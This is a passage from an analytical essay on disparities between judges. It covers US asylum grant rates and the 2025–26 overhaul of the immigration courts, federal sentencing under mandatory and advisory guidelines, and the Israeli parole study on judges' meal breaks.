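But those two judges were unusual. Of the 492 judges in that report, 61 had served in more than one court, and the median gap between their highest and lowest denial rates was only about nine percentage points. Most judges seem to keep their habits when they move, though some may have moved between courts with similar applicants. Detention also can't explain the gap in New York's main court, because TRAC reports the detained court separately. In the 2024 figures, judges' denial rates in the detained court also ranged widely, from 7.2% to 82.4%.

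Legal representation doesn't explain the gaps between judges much better. Even if one judge heard only applicants with lawyers and another heard only applicants without them, the averages in *Refugee Roulette* imply that their grant rates would differ by about 29 points, well short of the gaps in the largest courts. Random assignment should give each judge a similar share of represented applicants, though the shares may still differ somewhat because a lawyer who knows which judge has the case may decline to take it.

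Statistical controls provide weaker evidence than random assignment. In a 2016 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that outcomes varied between judges. It acknowledged that it had no measure of the merits of individual claims, so it couldn't rule out that differences in merit explained the variation.

### Reform or toleration

After TRAC published its first judge-by-judge figures in 2006, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales ordered a review, and EOIR tried to narrow the gaps between judges with more training, mentoring and supervision. According to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, the gaps had narrowed by 2008–2010 but then grew by an average of 27% across sixteen courts in 2011–2016. Boston's gap rose from 11.5 percentage points to 37.5, and San Francisco's from 60.1 to 82.4.

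TRAC suspects that pressure to clear the backlog left judges with less time for training and discussion, but says the evidence doesn't establish this. Some of the increase may also come from how it was measured, because the later period was twice as long. This gave more judges time to reach the minimum number of decisions, and a larger group tends to have more extreme members.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues rejected quotas for grants and denials. They recommended more comprehensive training, more effective and more independent appellate review, and other steps to make the system more professional. According to Fischman, they also wanted better screening of new judges and more resources. A quota would make judges' grant rates more equal, but a judge who had used up her grants might have to refuse a genuine refugee.

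Stephen Legomsky, a specialist in immigration law, replied in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review* with *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*. According to Fischman, Legomsky agreed that bureaucratic controls would make rulings more consistent, but opposed them because they could increase errors and weaken judges' independence. He expected the milder reforms to bring only "marginal improvements", partly because he thought the law leaves many asylum cases open. If so, those cases have no legally right answer that better training could help a judge find. Fischman adds that when a case is purely a matter of discretion, it isn't obvious why an appeal court should exercise that discretion instead of the first judge.

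Whether reform can make rulings more consistent depends largely on what the judges disagree about. If one judge knows the situation in Colombia better than another, training and research could make both more accurate. If they disagree about how much danger makes a fear well-founded, the Board could set a precedent, which would make rulings more consistent even if it were arbitrary. Disagreements about credibility are the hardest to reduce. When two judges disagree about whether somebody threatened the applicant, one of them is wrong, but a reviewer who reads the transcript has no better way of knowing which. Grant rates don't show how much of the disagreement comes from each source, so they can't settle whether Legomsky was too pessimistic. The improvement after 2006 is mildly encouraging for the reformers, but it didn't last.

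Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, accepts that the merits of the cases can't explain the "eye-popping disparities", but treats the disparities as a familiar problem of agencies that decide large numbers of cases. For comparison, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite Robert Dixon's 1972 study of 252 officials who heard appeals from people whom the Social Security Administration had refused disability benefits. Most of them, 153, overturned between 36% and 55% of the refusals, while 26 overturned 21% to 30% and 19 overturned 66% to 80%. Dixon called this spread "striking and disturbing", although it is much narrower than the one among New York's immigration judges.

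The Social Security Administration later adopted a grid, a set of tables that gives the result for many disability claims once an official has established facts such as the claimant's age, education and work experience. Fischman notes that the agency justified the grid as a way to make decisions more consistent. It would be hard to do the same for asylum, because a judge would still have to decide whether the threat to the applicant was real before using a table to find the result.

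Appellate review, one of the main reforms proposed in *Refugee Roulette*, has also become harder to provide. According to EOIR's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026), the Board received 99,603 new appeals of all kinds in fiscal year 2025 and completed 35,362. At the end of December 2025, 219,945 appeals were pending. The Board completed nearly 46,400 in fiscal year 2026 (EOIR, 2026), still fewer than half the number filed the year before.

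### The new bench and the fall in grants

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration changed the immigration courts far more than any of these reformers had proposed. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 judges resigned or were fired over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38% of the 735 judges serving at the end of fiscal year 2024. Under President Biden, an average of about 5% left each year. EOIR hired more than 300 permanent judges in fiscal year 2026, which it describes as a record.

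Judges decided roughly 14,000 asylum claims in June 2026. They denied 94.1% and granted 5.5%, giving asylum to 771 people. The other 0.4% of applicants received a different form of protection.

The decline began before the change of president. TRAC reports that the grant rate was above 50% earlier in Biden's term and had fallen to 32% by the end of it. The rate was 19.2% in August 2025, and TRAC saw no break in the trend through that month when the administration changed. By early 2026 it had dropped much further, to 6.4% in January, 4.9% in February and 5.1% in March, according to Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on an asylum lawyer's blog. The rate seems to have levelled off at around 5% or 6% in the first half of the year.

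All of these rates leave out the many claims that end without a decision on asylum. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Immigration Court Data* puts grants at 12% of asylum outcomes in fiscal year 2025 and denials at 31%, with most of the remainder in a category called "other". Grants were about 28% of grants and denials combined. Someone could therefore make the courts look more generous or harsher by choosing which figure to cite.

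Replacing judges can't fully explain the fall, because the judges who stayed also changed. TRAC looked at 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. Perhaps some were afraid of losing their jobs. But these 130 judges remained after the administration had removed many of their colleagues, so they may not be typical of the judges serving in 2021.

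The law and the applicants also changed over those years. The lawyer who writes Asylumist thinks that two rules about people who arrived at the Mexican border have done the most to raise denials. The first, which the Biden administration introduced in 2023, barred asylum for most people who crossed without booking an appointment through a phone app. The second lets judges order applicants deported to a third country that has an agreement with the United States. Many applicants lose under these rules before any judge considers whether they face persecution. The lawyer also blames new precedents, new judges who seem keen to deny claims, and the weakness of many claims by people who entered under Biden.

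There is evidence that the mix of cases changed. According to EOIR's *Total Asylum Applications* (2026), people filed 66,794 asylum applications as a defence against deportation in fiscal year 2021 and 898,144 in 2024. So many new applicants are unlikely to have had claims of the same average strength as the earlier ones.

Nobody has shown how much of the fall in grant rates comes from stricter rules, weaker claims, new judges or frightened judges. Random assignment can't separate these causes. It would let a researcher compare a new judge with a long-serving colleague in the same court in the same month, but if every judge's grant rate falls at once, there is no unaffected judge to compare them with.

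The change may not be permanent either. In *Asylum courts got a reset. Congress should make it stick*, Rogers (2026) supports the change but argues that it won't last if it rests on firings and precedents, and wants Congress to write the rules into statute. Otherwise, a later administration could presumably hire different judges and issue different precedents, and the same applicant's chances would change again without any new law.

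### Why judges who deny nearly everything agree

EOIR says that its new judges are committed to hearing cases "fairly, expeditiously, and uniformly". Judges who almost never grant asylum will be largely uniform, whichever claims they grant. Suppose that two judges would each grant 55 of the same 1,000 claims, or 5.5%. They disagree most if they would grant entirely different claims. Even then, they would disagree about only 110 claims, or 11%, and would both refuse the other 890. Fischman's two judges, who would each grant half of the claims, could disagree about every claim.

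The 11% limit also holds for the average pair of judges in a larger court if the judges' grant rates average 5.5%, even if some are stricter than others. This is well below 28.8%, the least that New York's judges could have disagreed about Chinese claims in 2003. A court can therefore become much more consistent just by refusing more people. In the extreme case above, no claim would have succeeded before both judges, so every applicant who could have won would still have depended entirely on which judge she drew.

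A narrow gap between the denial rates of judges in the same court is little evidence of the quality of their rulings. In the TRAC data to September 2024, judges in Concord, California, denied between 2.0% and 25.3% of claims, and judges in Charlotte, North Carolina, denied between 73.2% and 96.7%. Both gaps are about 23 points, so the two courts were equally consistent by this measure. Their applicants may have been very different, and the rates don't show whether either court was applying the law correctly.

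The same is true of the national fall in grants. If 30% of the applicants in a court met the legal test and the judges granted 5.5% of the claims, at least 24.5% of the rulings would be wrong, however well the judges agreed. If only 5.5% met the test, the same judges might be making no mistakes. Someone would have to examine the claims to find out which is closer to the truth.

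## Federal sentencing before, under and after mandatory guidelines

In the asylum courts, new rules, new applicants and new judges arrived at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each mattered. Federal criminal sentencing provides a better test of whether rules make judges more alike. Detailed sentencing guidelines became binding on federal judges in November 1987, and the Supreme Court made them advisory in January 2005. If binding rules reduce differences between judges, those differences should have shrunk after 1987 and grown again after 2005.

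### Sentencing before 1987

Before the guidelines, Congress set a maximum sentence for each crime and left almost everything below it to the judge. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, explain that a judge could rely on nearly any information about the offender and did not have to say how she had weighed it. Appeal courts would not review a sentence within the statutory limits. Judges had this freedom because earlier reformers had hoped that prison would rehabilitate people. The judge therefore fitted the sentence to the offender, and a parole board later decided when he was ready to leave.

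Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, attacked this system in his 1973 book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, quote him as calling the range of choice open to judges "terrifying and intolerable for a society that professes devotion to the rule of law". One of his examples was draft evasion, for which some judges gave the maximum sentence while others gave almost no prison time to people who had broken the law on principle. Frankel said his point did not depend on which judges were right. He wanted an independent commission to take over much of the discretion of judges and parole boards. He also helped organise the 1974 survey in which fifty judges sentenced the same offenders, and its results seemed to confirm what he had argued from anecdotes.

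Both liberals and conservatives supported his proposal. Liberals worried that similar offenders were getting unequal treatment, and conservatives also thought that many judges and parole boards were too lenient. Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican, sponsored the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. It created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, and it abolished parole for people sentenced under them. Liberals and conservatives could agree on reducing disparity without agreeing on whether to raise the lenient sentences or lower the harsh ones.

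### How the guidelines turn a crime into a range

*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) describes how a judge calculates the sentencing range under the guidelines. The judge places the crime at one of 43 offence levels and the offender in one of six criminal history categories. Each type of crime has a starting level, such as 4 for trespass and 32 for kidnapping, and the judge adds or subtracts levels for facts such as the use of a gun or the amount of money lost. The offender's earlier sentences add points, which determine the criminal history category. The judge then finds the box for that level and category in a table of 258 boxes, each of which gives a range in months. The top of the range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

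Suppose a man hands a bank teller a note threatening to kill her and leaves with $5,000. Robbery starts at level 20. The judge adds two levels because the money belonged to a bank and two more for the death threat, which makes 24. She subtracts three because he accepted responsibility and pleaded guilty early, which leaves 21. He has two earlier convictions. One led to two years in prison, which counts for three points, and the other led to six months, which counts for two. Five points put him in category III, where the sentencing table gives a range of 46 to 57 months for level 21. With no record he would have faced 37 to 46 months. Before 1987, a judge could have given him anything from probation to 20 years.

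While the guidelines were mandatory, a judge could depart from the range only in limited circumstances. She could go outside it if the case had a feature the Commission had not adequately considered, but she had to give her reasons, and the losing side could appeal. She could also go below it if the prosecutor asked her to reward the defendant for helping to prosecute someone else.

The calculation itself leaves room for disagreement. Judges must decide, for example, whether somebody played a "minor" or a "minimal" part in a crime. Probation officers usually do the first calculation, and Hofer and a colleague sent 46 of them the same description of a drug conspiracy with four defendants. The officers' answers for the least involved defendant implied sentences ranging from one year to five. The Commission later clarified the rule that had caused much of the disagreement, so the spread might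 be smaller today.

### Did judges move closer together?

Anderson and colleagues studied 77,201 cases from 26 federal court offices between 1981 and 1993. They kept only offices that seemed to assign cases at random, based on interviews with clerks and tests of whether drug, fraud and other cases were spread evenly among the judges. Some clerks drew the judges' names from a deck of cards. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero, because clerks assign cases before anyone knows who will be convicted.

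They then estimated the gap between the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office. The expected gap was about 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. It fell less in months than as a share of the average sentence because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35.

Comparing judges' raw averages would have greatly exaggerated the disparity. In 1986–87, the raw averages of two judges in the same office differed by about 31% of the average sentence. But when Anderson and colleagues randomly reassigned the real sentences, as if all the judges were identical, the averages still differed by about 24%, because a handful of very long sentences can raise one judge's average by chance. The 17% figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for these chance differences.

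The fall also appears when the same judges are compared over time, which suggests that new appointments did not cause it. The gap for these judges fell from 17–18% to between 8% and 13%, depending on the years compared. The most cautious comparison leaves out 1988, when many judges were still waiting to learn whether the guidelines were constitutional. It shows a fall from about 17% to 13%, which is small enough to be due to chance.

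Hofer and colleagues used a different measure, the share of the variance in sentences attributable to the judge. They compared offenders sentenced in 1984–85 with those sentenced in 1994–95. For 42 judges in nine cities who served in both periods, the share fell from 2.32% to 1.24%. For all the judges in 41 cities, it fell from 2.40% to 1.64%. They called the decline a modest success.

These shares look small mainly because crimes differ so much in seriousness. In months, the typical effect of a judge in the nine cities was 7.9 before the guidelines and 7.6 under them. In the 41 cities it rose slightly, from 8.9 to 9.7. The judge's share fell because sentences as a whole became more spread out. The figures for the nine cities imply that the standard deviation of all sentences grew from about 52 months to about 68.

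Both measures are useful. If every sentence in a court doubled, the gap between its judges in months would double too, even though their relative severity would be unchanged. A relative measure is therefore better for judging whether the guidelines constrained the judges. But the gap in months shows how much longer a defendant serves after drawing a harsh judge, and on this evidence it was about as large as before.

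The choice of measure can reverse the result. The economist Joel Waldfogel compared sentences in 1984–87 with those in 1988–90 in three cities. Judges' average distance from their court's mean rose from 4.2 to 9.9 months in New Haven and from 5.8 to 10.4 months in Manhattan, and hardly changed in San Francisco. Hofer and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own data. They reached Waldfogel's conclusion with his measure, but found that disparity fell in all three cities when they used the share of variance in sentences associated with the judge.

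The results also varied by crime. The judge's share of the variance fell from 7.5% to 4.6% in drug cases, but rose from 5.9% to 10.4% in immigration cases and from 15.8% to 18.9% in robbery cases. Hofer and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance depended on the combination of judge and type of crime, which is one form of pattern noise. This share rose in the nine cities and fell in the 41. So there is some evidence that the guidelines reduced level noise relative to the spread of sentences, but no clear evidence that they made judges agree more about which crimes deserved harsher sentences.

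The guidelines may not have caused all of the decline in disparity. In 1986 Congress had enacted mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which no judge could ignore. The guidelines applied only to crimes committed from November 1987, and some judges refused to use them until 1989. Anderson and colleagues estimate that judges used the guidelines to sentence only about half of the defendants whose cases began in 1988 and 1989, yet disparity fell most sharply in those years. They suspect that the mandatory minimums contributed substantially.

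### Sentences and time served

Parole makes the comparison with the years before 1987 even harder. Hofer and colleagues say that judges in those years expected parole to cut a sentence by between one-third and two-thirds. Under the guidelines there was no parole, and good behaviour could reduce a sentence by at most about 13%. A comparison of announced sentences therefore treats ten years in 1985 as equal to ten years in 1995, although the second offender would probably have spent far longer in prison.

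The parole board had its own guidelines, based on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. If two similar offenders got very different sentences, the board could release them after similar periods. The disparity that Frankel complained about may therefore have been smaller in time served than in the sentences themselves.

The Sentencing Commission tried to allow for this in a 1991 evaluation, which compared eight groups of similar offenders before and after the guidelines. The spread of announced sentences fell in every group. Among unarmed bank robbers with earlier convictions, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles shrank from 138 months to 26. The spread of expected time served also fell in every group, but only three of the eight reductions were statistically significant. The groups were small and covered only four types of crime.

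Hofer and colleagues still count this as a success, because the guidelines made announced sentences reflect the time prisoners would actually serve without making time served less uniform. This seems fair, but if the parole board had already removed much of the disparity in time served, binding judges to the guidelines reduced that disparity less than studies of announced sentences suggest. Anderson and colleagues reply that the announcement matters in its own right. A judge speaks for the community when she passes sentence, and two judges who announce very different punishments for the same crime undermine that message even if the offenders serve the same amount of time.

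### *Booker* and the end of binding guidelines

Under the mandatory guidelines, judges decided many of the facts that set the sentencing range, such as the quantity of drugs. They needed only to find a fact more likely than not, whereas a jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this practice violated the right to a jury trial. A different majority of the justices then made the guidelines advisory, rather than requiring juries to find those facts. Judges must still calculate the range and take it into account, but they can choose another sentence if they think it better serves the purposes Congress listed, which include avoiding unwarranted disparity.

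The Court loosened the system further in 2007. In *Gall*, it told appeals courts to defer to trial judges even when they sentenced outside the range. In *Kimbrough*, it allowed judges to reject a guideline because they disagreed with the policy behind it. Yang calculates that appeals courts reversed or sent back 36% of the sentencing decisions appealed to them in 2006 and 26% in 2008.

The strictness of the rules had also changed before 2005. In 1996 the Supreme Court told appeal courts to give trial judges more leeway to depart from the range. The essay *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* (2025) notes that the rate of downward departures for reasons other than helping prosecutors then doubled, though from a low base. In 2003 Congress told appeal courts to review departures much more strictly, and according to Yang the number fell. Judges seem to have responded each time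 to how closely appeal courts would review their sentences. This makes it more plausible that the changes in sentencing after 1987 and 2005 were effects of the rules and not just a coincidence.

Still, nobody could be sure that *Booker* would make much difference. Many judges had spent their whole careers on the bench applying the guidelines. Every judge still had to start from the guideline range, which might act as an anchor, much as a prosecutor's demand does. But most judges liked having the choice. In a 2010 survey by the Sentencing Commission, 75% of federal trial judges said advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory system.

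### The gap after *Booker*

Ryan Scott produced the first detailed evidence, using 2,262 cases sentenced by ten judges in Boston between 2001 and 2008. As Yang summarises his results, the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker*. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average sentences of the more lenient and more severe judges came to differ by more than two years. Some judges sentenced below the guideline range in about 16% of their cases, as they had before *Booker*, while others did so in as many as 53%. Scott thought that some judges who stayed within the range did so because they agreed with it.

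In the published version of *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Yang linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them and found that disparity between judges had doubled nationally since the guidelines became advisory. Her earlier working paper, which used a larger set of records from 2000 to 2009, gives the change in months. It compares an average judge with one who is a standard deviation harsher, or harsher than about five in six colleagues. Being assigned the harsher judge added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*.

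Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* were more likely to leave the guideline range than those who had worked under the mandatory system. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents and female judges gave shorter sentences, and they made more use of the discretion *Booker* gave them. If the difference between earlier and later appointees comes from experience with binding rules, disparity should keep growing as the earlier appointees retire.

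The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers a longer period, from 2005 to 2017. According to Lee, writing for Law360, the Commission examined almost 150,000 cases in 30 cities, all cases in which judges had significant discretion. It calculated the average percentage difference between each judge's sentences and the bottom of the guideline range, then compared judges within each city. The gap between the highest and lowest judges in a city averaged 18.2 percentage points between *Booker* and *Gall*, 23.7 from then to 2011, and 27.6 after that. Disparity grew over the whole period in 25 of the 30 cities.

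The extremes can move apart just because a longer period includes more judges, as with TRAC's figures for asylum. The standard deviation is less sensitive to this. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that it rose from 5.8 to 7.7 and then to 8.3 in the 27 cities that had enough judges for the calculation, so most of the growth came soon after *Gall*. Because the Commission's first period begins after *Booker*, these figures show that differences between judges grew under advisory guidelines, but not how large they were when the guidelines were mandatory.

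The main national studies measure different things:

| Study | Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Expected gap between two judges, as a share of the average sentence | 17% (1986–87) | 11% (1988–93) |
| Hofer and colleagues | Judge's share of the variance in sentences, same judges in nine cities | 2.3% (1984–85) | 1.2% (1994–95) |
| Yang | Extra prison time from a judge one standard deviation harsher than average | 2.6 months (before *Booker*) | 5.3 months (after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*) |
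| U.S. Sentencing Commission | Distance between the extreme judges in a city, relative to the guideline minimum | 18.2 points (2005–07) | 27.6 points (2011–17) |

Unlike the other measures, the Commission's takes the guideline range as given. If a prosecutor's choice of charge raises the range and the sentence together, the Commission's measure may hardly change, while Yang's measure in months would reflect the longer sentence.

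After *Booker*, the gap between judges, measured in months, seems to have returned to about its size before the guidelines. For convicted defendants, Anderson and colleagues estimated an expected gap between two judges of 5.7 months just before the guidelines and 4.4 months in their early years. Yang's figures can be roughly converted to the same measure by assuming that judges' averages follow a bell curve, which makes the expected gap about 1.13 standard deviations. This gives about 3 months before *Booker* and 6 months afterwards. Relative to the average sentence, the gap was probably still smaller after *Booker* than before the guidelines, at around 12% compared with 17%, because sentences had become longer.

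But before 1987 most offenders left prison early on parole, which would have shrunk the old gap. The choice of judge may therefore have affected time served more after *Booker* than when Frankel was writing. This is a rough estimate, since the studies used different courts and methods.

Differences between places also grew. Hofer and colleagues found that the city where an offender was sentenced accounted for 6.2% of the variance in drug sentences before the mandatory guidelines and 12.7% under them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inter-District Report* (2020) found that sentencing practices in different districts moved further apart after *Booker*. As with the gaps between asylum courts, some of this may reflect differences in the cases, but some probably reflects local habits, because prosecutors' offices had very different policies.

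### Discretion moved to prosecutors

Fixing the sentence for a given set of facts gives more power to whoever chooses the facts and the charges. Suppose the bank robber had shown the teller a gun. The prosecutor could rely on the guidelines' increase for the gun, which would raise his range to 63 to 78 months, or charge him with a separate firearms offence that adds at least seven years to his robbery sentence. Hofer and colleagues cite research showing that prosecutors brought this kind of charge in fewer than half the cases where the facts seemed to support it.

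Rewards for cooperation varied just as much. Under the mandatory guidelines, only a prosecutor could request a lower sentence for a defendant's substantial assistance. Anderson and colleagues report that in 1994 judges granted such reductions in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. A difference in how much defendants helped probably does not explain this nearly sixfold gap. An undercover agent could also affect the sentence by deciding how much of a drug to buy, since the guidelines tied the offence level to the drug's weight.

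Lawyers also used plea bargains to get around the guidelines. Ilene Nagel, a former member of the Sentencing Commission, and the law professor Stephen Schulhofer reviewed case files and interviewed people in ten districts. They estimated that this happened in 20% to 35% of the cases that ended in a guilty plea. Sometimes the two sides agreed on a version of the facts that left out part of the crime. In many of these cases the judge and both lawyers probably thought the guideline sentence was too harsh. But a defendant with a less flexible prosecutor would have received the full sentence for the same conduct.

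Comparing judges within a courthouse can miss this problem completely. If each prosecutor appears before every judge, a harsh prosecutor raises all the judges' average sentences by about the same amount, so the gaps between judges stay the same. The fall in inter-judge disparity found by the 1990s studies could therefore be real even if the total effect of luck on a defendant's sentence stayed the same or grew. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure whether disparity between prosecutors had increased. No good record exists of how large that disparity was before 1987.

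Yang found that prosecutors seemed to apply mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the judge, possibly by filing new charges after they learned who had the case. In the working paper, leaving out cases with mandatory minimums cut the measured disparity between judges almost in half. So some of the apparent difference between judges after *Booker* is probably due to how prosecutors behave in front of them. Yang therefore argues that reducing judges' discretion again could backfire, and favors strengthening appellate review and abolishing mandatory minimums instead.

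### When unlike cases get the same sentence

Uniform rules can also be unfair because they leave out something that matters. Under the guidelines, judges were supposed to give little weight to most personal circumstances, so an offender who was the only carer of small children would usually face the same sentencing range as one with no dependants. Hofer and colleagues see arguments on both sides, since the offender without children might fairly object if a parent went free for the same crime. The guidelines moved much of the decision about which differences count from judges to a commission in Washington.

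The drug rules drew the most criticism. They depended so heavily on weight that a courier paid a small fee could face a similar starting level to the shipment's owner, although judges could adjust for their roles. Congress also set minimum sentences that treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. The Sentencing Commission concluded that there was no sufficient policy reason for this ratio and tried to change its own guidelines in 1995, but Congress blocked the change. Judges who applied the ratio faithfully would have been consistent with each other but, in the Commission's view, too harsh on crack offenders.

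Mandatory minimums were even cruder, because they often depended on a single fact. Yang quotes Kennedy, who sponsored the 1984 Act, objecting that these laws give the same sentence to people with different degrees of guilt and different criminal records. Mandatory minimums fit poorly with the guidelines' sentencing table, which has 258 boxes to separate such people.

Part of the increase in uniformity came from greater severity. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the average sentence rose from 24 months in 1984–85 to 38 in 1992–93, and the share of cases ending in a conviction without prison time fell from 35% to 24%. Judges can become more alike when lenient outcomes disappear, as with asylum judges who refuse nearly everyone. Anderson and colleagues warn against treating the fall in disparity as a simple vindication of the guidelines, though they don't claim that greater severity explains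 all of it.

The same problem arises in reverse after *Booker*. In nearly every city the Commission studied, judges' average sentences were below the guideline minimum. A critic quoted by Law360 said the disparity generally came from judges who wanted to be more lenient than "overly severe guidelines." If the guidelines were too harsh, some of the new disparity came from judges who had started giving fairer sentences, which didn't help defendants assigned to stricter judges. The more lenient judges would then resemble the judge in Fischman's example, whose correct rulings made her court less consistent.

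### Racial gaps

The Sentencing Reform Act was also meant to prevent discrimination, and some reformers had thought that taking discretion away from judges was the only way to do it. But the gap between the average sentences of Black and white defendants grew under the mandatory guidelines. Hofer and colleagues attribute this mostly to harsher penalties for drug and gun crimes, especially crack offenses, for which most of the people sentenced were Black. Such rules could widen the gap even if every judge applied them without prejudice.

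*Booker* raised the opposite worry, that judges with more freedom might treat Black defendants worse. In *Free at Last?*, Yang reports that Black defendants received sentences about five months longer than white defendants with similar offences and recorded traits. Using random assignment, she also found that racial disparities after *Booker* were larger among judges appointed after the decision than among those who had worked under binding guidelines. Yang thinks the earlier appointees had become used to the guidelines. But they had also been on the bench longer and may have differed from the newer judges in other ways.

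Prosecutors also contributed to the racial gap. Yang found that after *Booker* they responded to judges' greater freedom by charging Black defendants with offenses whose mandatory minimums determined the sentence. Judges had little power to reduce the gap in those cases.

Researchers disagree about whether racial gaps in sentencing grew overall after *Booker*. The Sentencing Commission has reported that they did, but a reanalysis by Jeffery Ulmer and colleagues found no significant change in the gap in sentence length. Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach attributed recent increases mainly to mandatory minimums, and suggested that judges' discretion might reduce the gap. The Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), an advocacy fact sheet, states that the gap between Black and white defendants had fallen significantly since *Booker*.

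Some of these findings may be compatible. When Congress reduces penalties for crack, the gap between Black and white defendants' average sentences can shrink even as the gap between those convicted of similar crimes grows. And a researcher who controls for a mandatory minimum excludes from the estimate any bias in the decision to charge it, so a study designed to isolate what judges do can find little discrimination even if the system as a whole treats Black defendants worse.

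### Twenty years of advisory guidelines

*Booker* did not lead to generally shorter sentences. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* cites Commission figures showing that the average federal sentence rose from 47.9 months in fiscal year 2003 to 52 in fiscal year 2023. The mix of crimes changed, with fewer drug cases and more immigration cases, but average sentences also rose for drug trafficking, from 76.9 to 82 months, and for fraud, from 14.4 to 22. Although the decision concerned the right to a jury, it did not lead to more jury trials. The Commission counted 2,996 trials in 2003 and 1,824 in 2023, when more than 97% of sentenced defendants had pleaded guilty.

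Congress never replaced the advisory system. In 2016, William Pryor, a federal appeals judge who later led the Sentencing Commission, proposed simpler guidelines that would again have bound judges in most cases. Supporters of judicial discretion opposed the proposal, partly because they feared that any new binding system would bring longer sentences.

The Commission made a larger change to its manual in November 2025, when it removed most of the provisions on departures. A judge now calculates the range and then goes straight to the broader purposes of sentencing that Congress listed. Judges had already come to rely mainly on those purposes after *Booker*, so the change may not affect sentences much. The disparity studies described above predate the change, as their data end in 2017 or earlier. A new study could compare judges in the same courthouse before and after November 2025, but it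 would need several years of cases to detect a small effect.

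## The parole study and judges' meal breaks

Sentencing guidelines can narrow the gap between harsh and lenient judges, but they do little about a judge who would rule differently on the same case an hour later. The best-known evidence of this variation, called occasion noise, comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after the judge stopped to eat. The researchers presented this as a test of the saying that justice is what the judge ate for breakfast.

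### Fifty days of hearings

The data cover 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had about 22 years' experience on average. They presided over two parole boards that together handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker sat on each board to advise the judge. Parole requests made up 78% of the cases. In the rest, prisoners or parolees asked for changes to their conditions, such as a move to another prison or the removal of a tracking device.

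A judge heard about 23 of these cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. She stopped twice to eat, once for a late-morning snack of a sandwich and fruit and once for lunch, which divided the day into three sessions. The snack break lasted just under 40 minutes on average and lunch just under an hour. The judge chose when to take the breaks, so the sessions varied in length. The first had from 2 to 28 cases.

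The judges rejected 64.2% of the requests, but 48.4% of these rejections were postponements, which the board reviewed about a month later on average. So roughly 36% of all rulings were favourable, 33% were outright refusals and 31% were postponements. Danziger and colleagues counted a postponement as a rejection because it leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged for the time being. This is a reasonable choice, but the judges probably postponed many of the requests they heard late in a session, so a favourable rate near zero at that point does not mean that they finally refused nearly all of them.

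The researchers used logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of a favourable ruling, to test whether differences between prisoners explained the pattern. They gave each judge a separate baseline, so a lenient judge with many early cases could not create the pattern. They also controlled for the seriousness of the crime, months served, earlier prison terms, plans for rehabilitation, sex, ethnicity and the number of cases the judge had already decided that day.

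In the first version reported, the odds of a favourable ruling were 2.3 times as high for the first case of the day as for cases after the third in the same session. The corresponding figures were 2.9 for the first case after the snack and nearly 18 for the first case after lunch. The advantage was less consistent for the second and third cases in a session. Six of the nine variables marking the first three cases in each session were statistically significant at the 5% level.

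A judge who had already granted a large share of that day's requests was more likely to grant the next one. This counts against another possible explanation, that judges had a rough daily quota of favourable rulings and used it up early, since a quota should have made them less likely to grant it.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that the cause might be mental depletion, the theory that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource and that people who run low on it choose whatever takes least effort. Refusing a request seemed to be easier for the judges, since favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, and favourable written decisions were nearly twice as long. But the researchers acknowledged that they had no measure of the judges' mental state. Because the judges ate during every break, the data also can't separate the effect of food from the effect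 of rest or a better mood.

They also wrote that their findings support the view that law is indeterminate. This doesn't follow, even if meal breaks did change the rulings, because a ruling that would have gone the other way after lunch may be a mistake.

### How the boards ordered their cases

The study depends on early and late cases being alike, and Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to think they were. The judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, so she could not time her break to suit the cases that followed. With rare exceptions, the order of cases depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room from which they could not follow the hearings, and left through a different door, so they could not notice that going early was an advantage.

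The recorded facts about the prisoners also varied little with their place in the order. Four of the 20 correlations between place and the seriousness of a case were significant, but all four were small and they were not all in the same direction. Prisoners heard early in a session had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have lowered their chances of parole.

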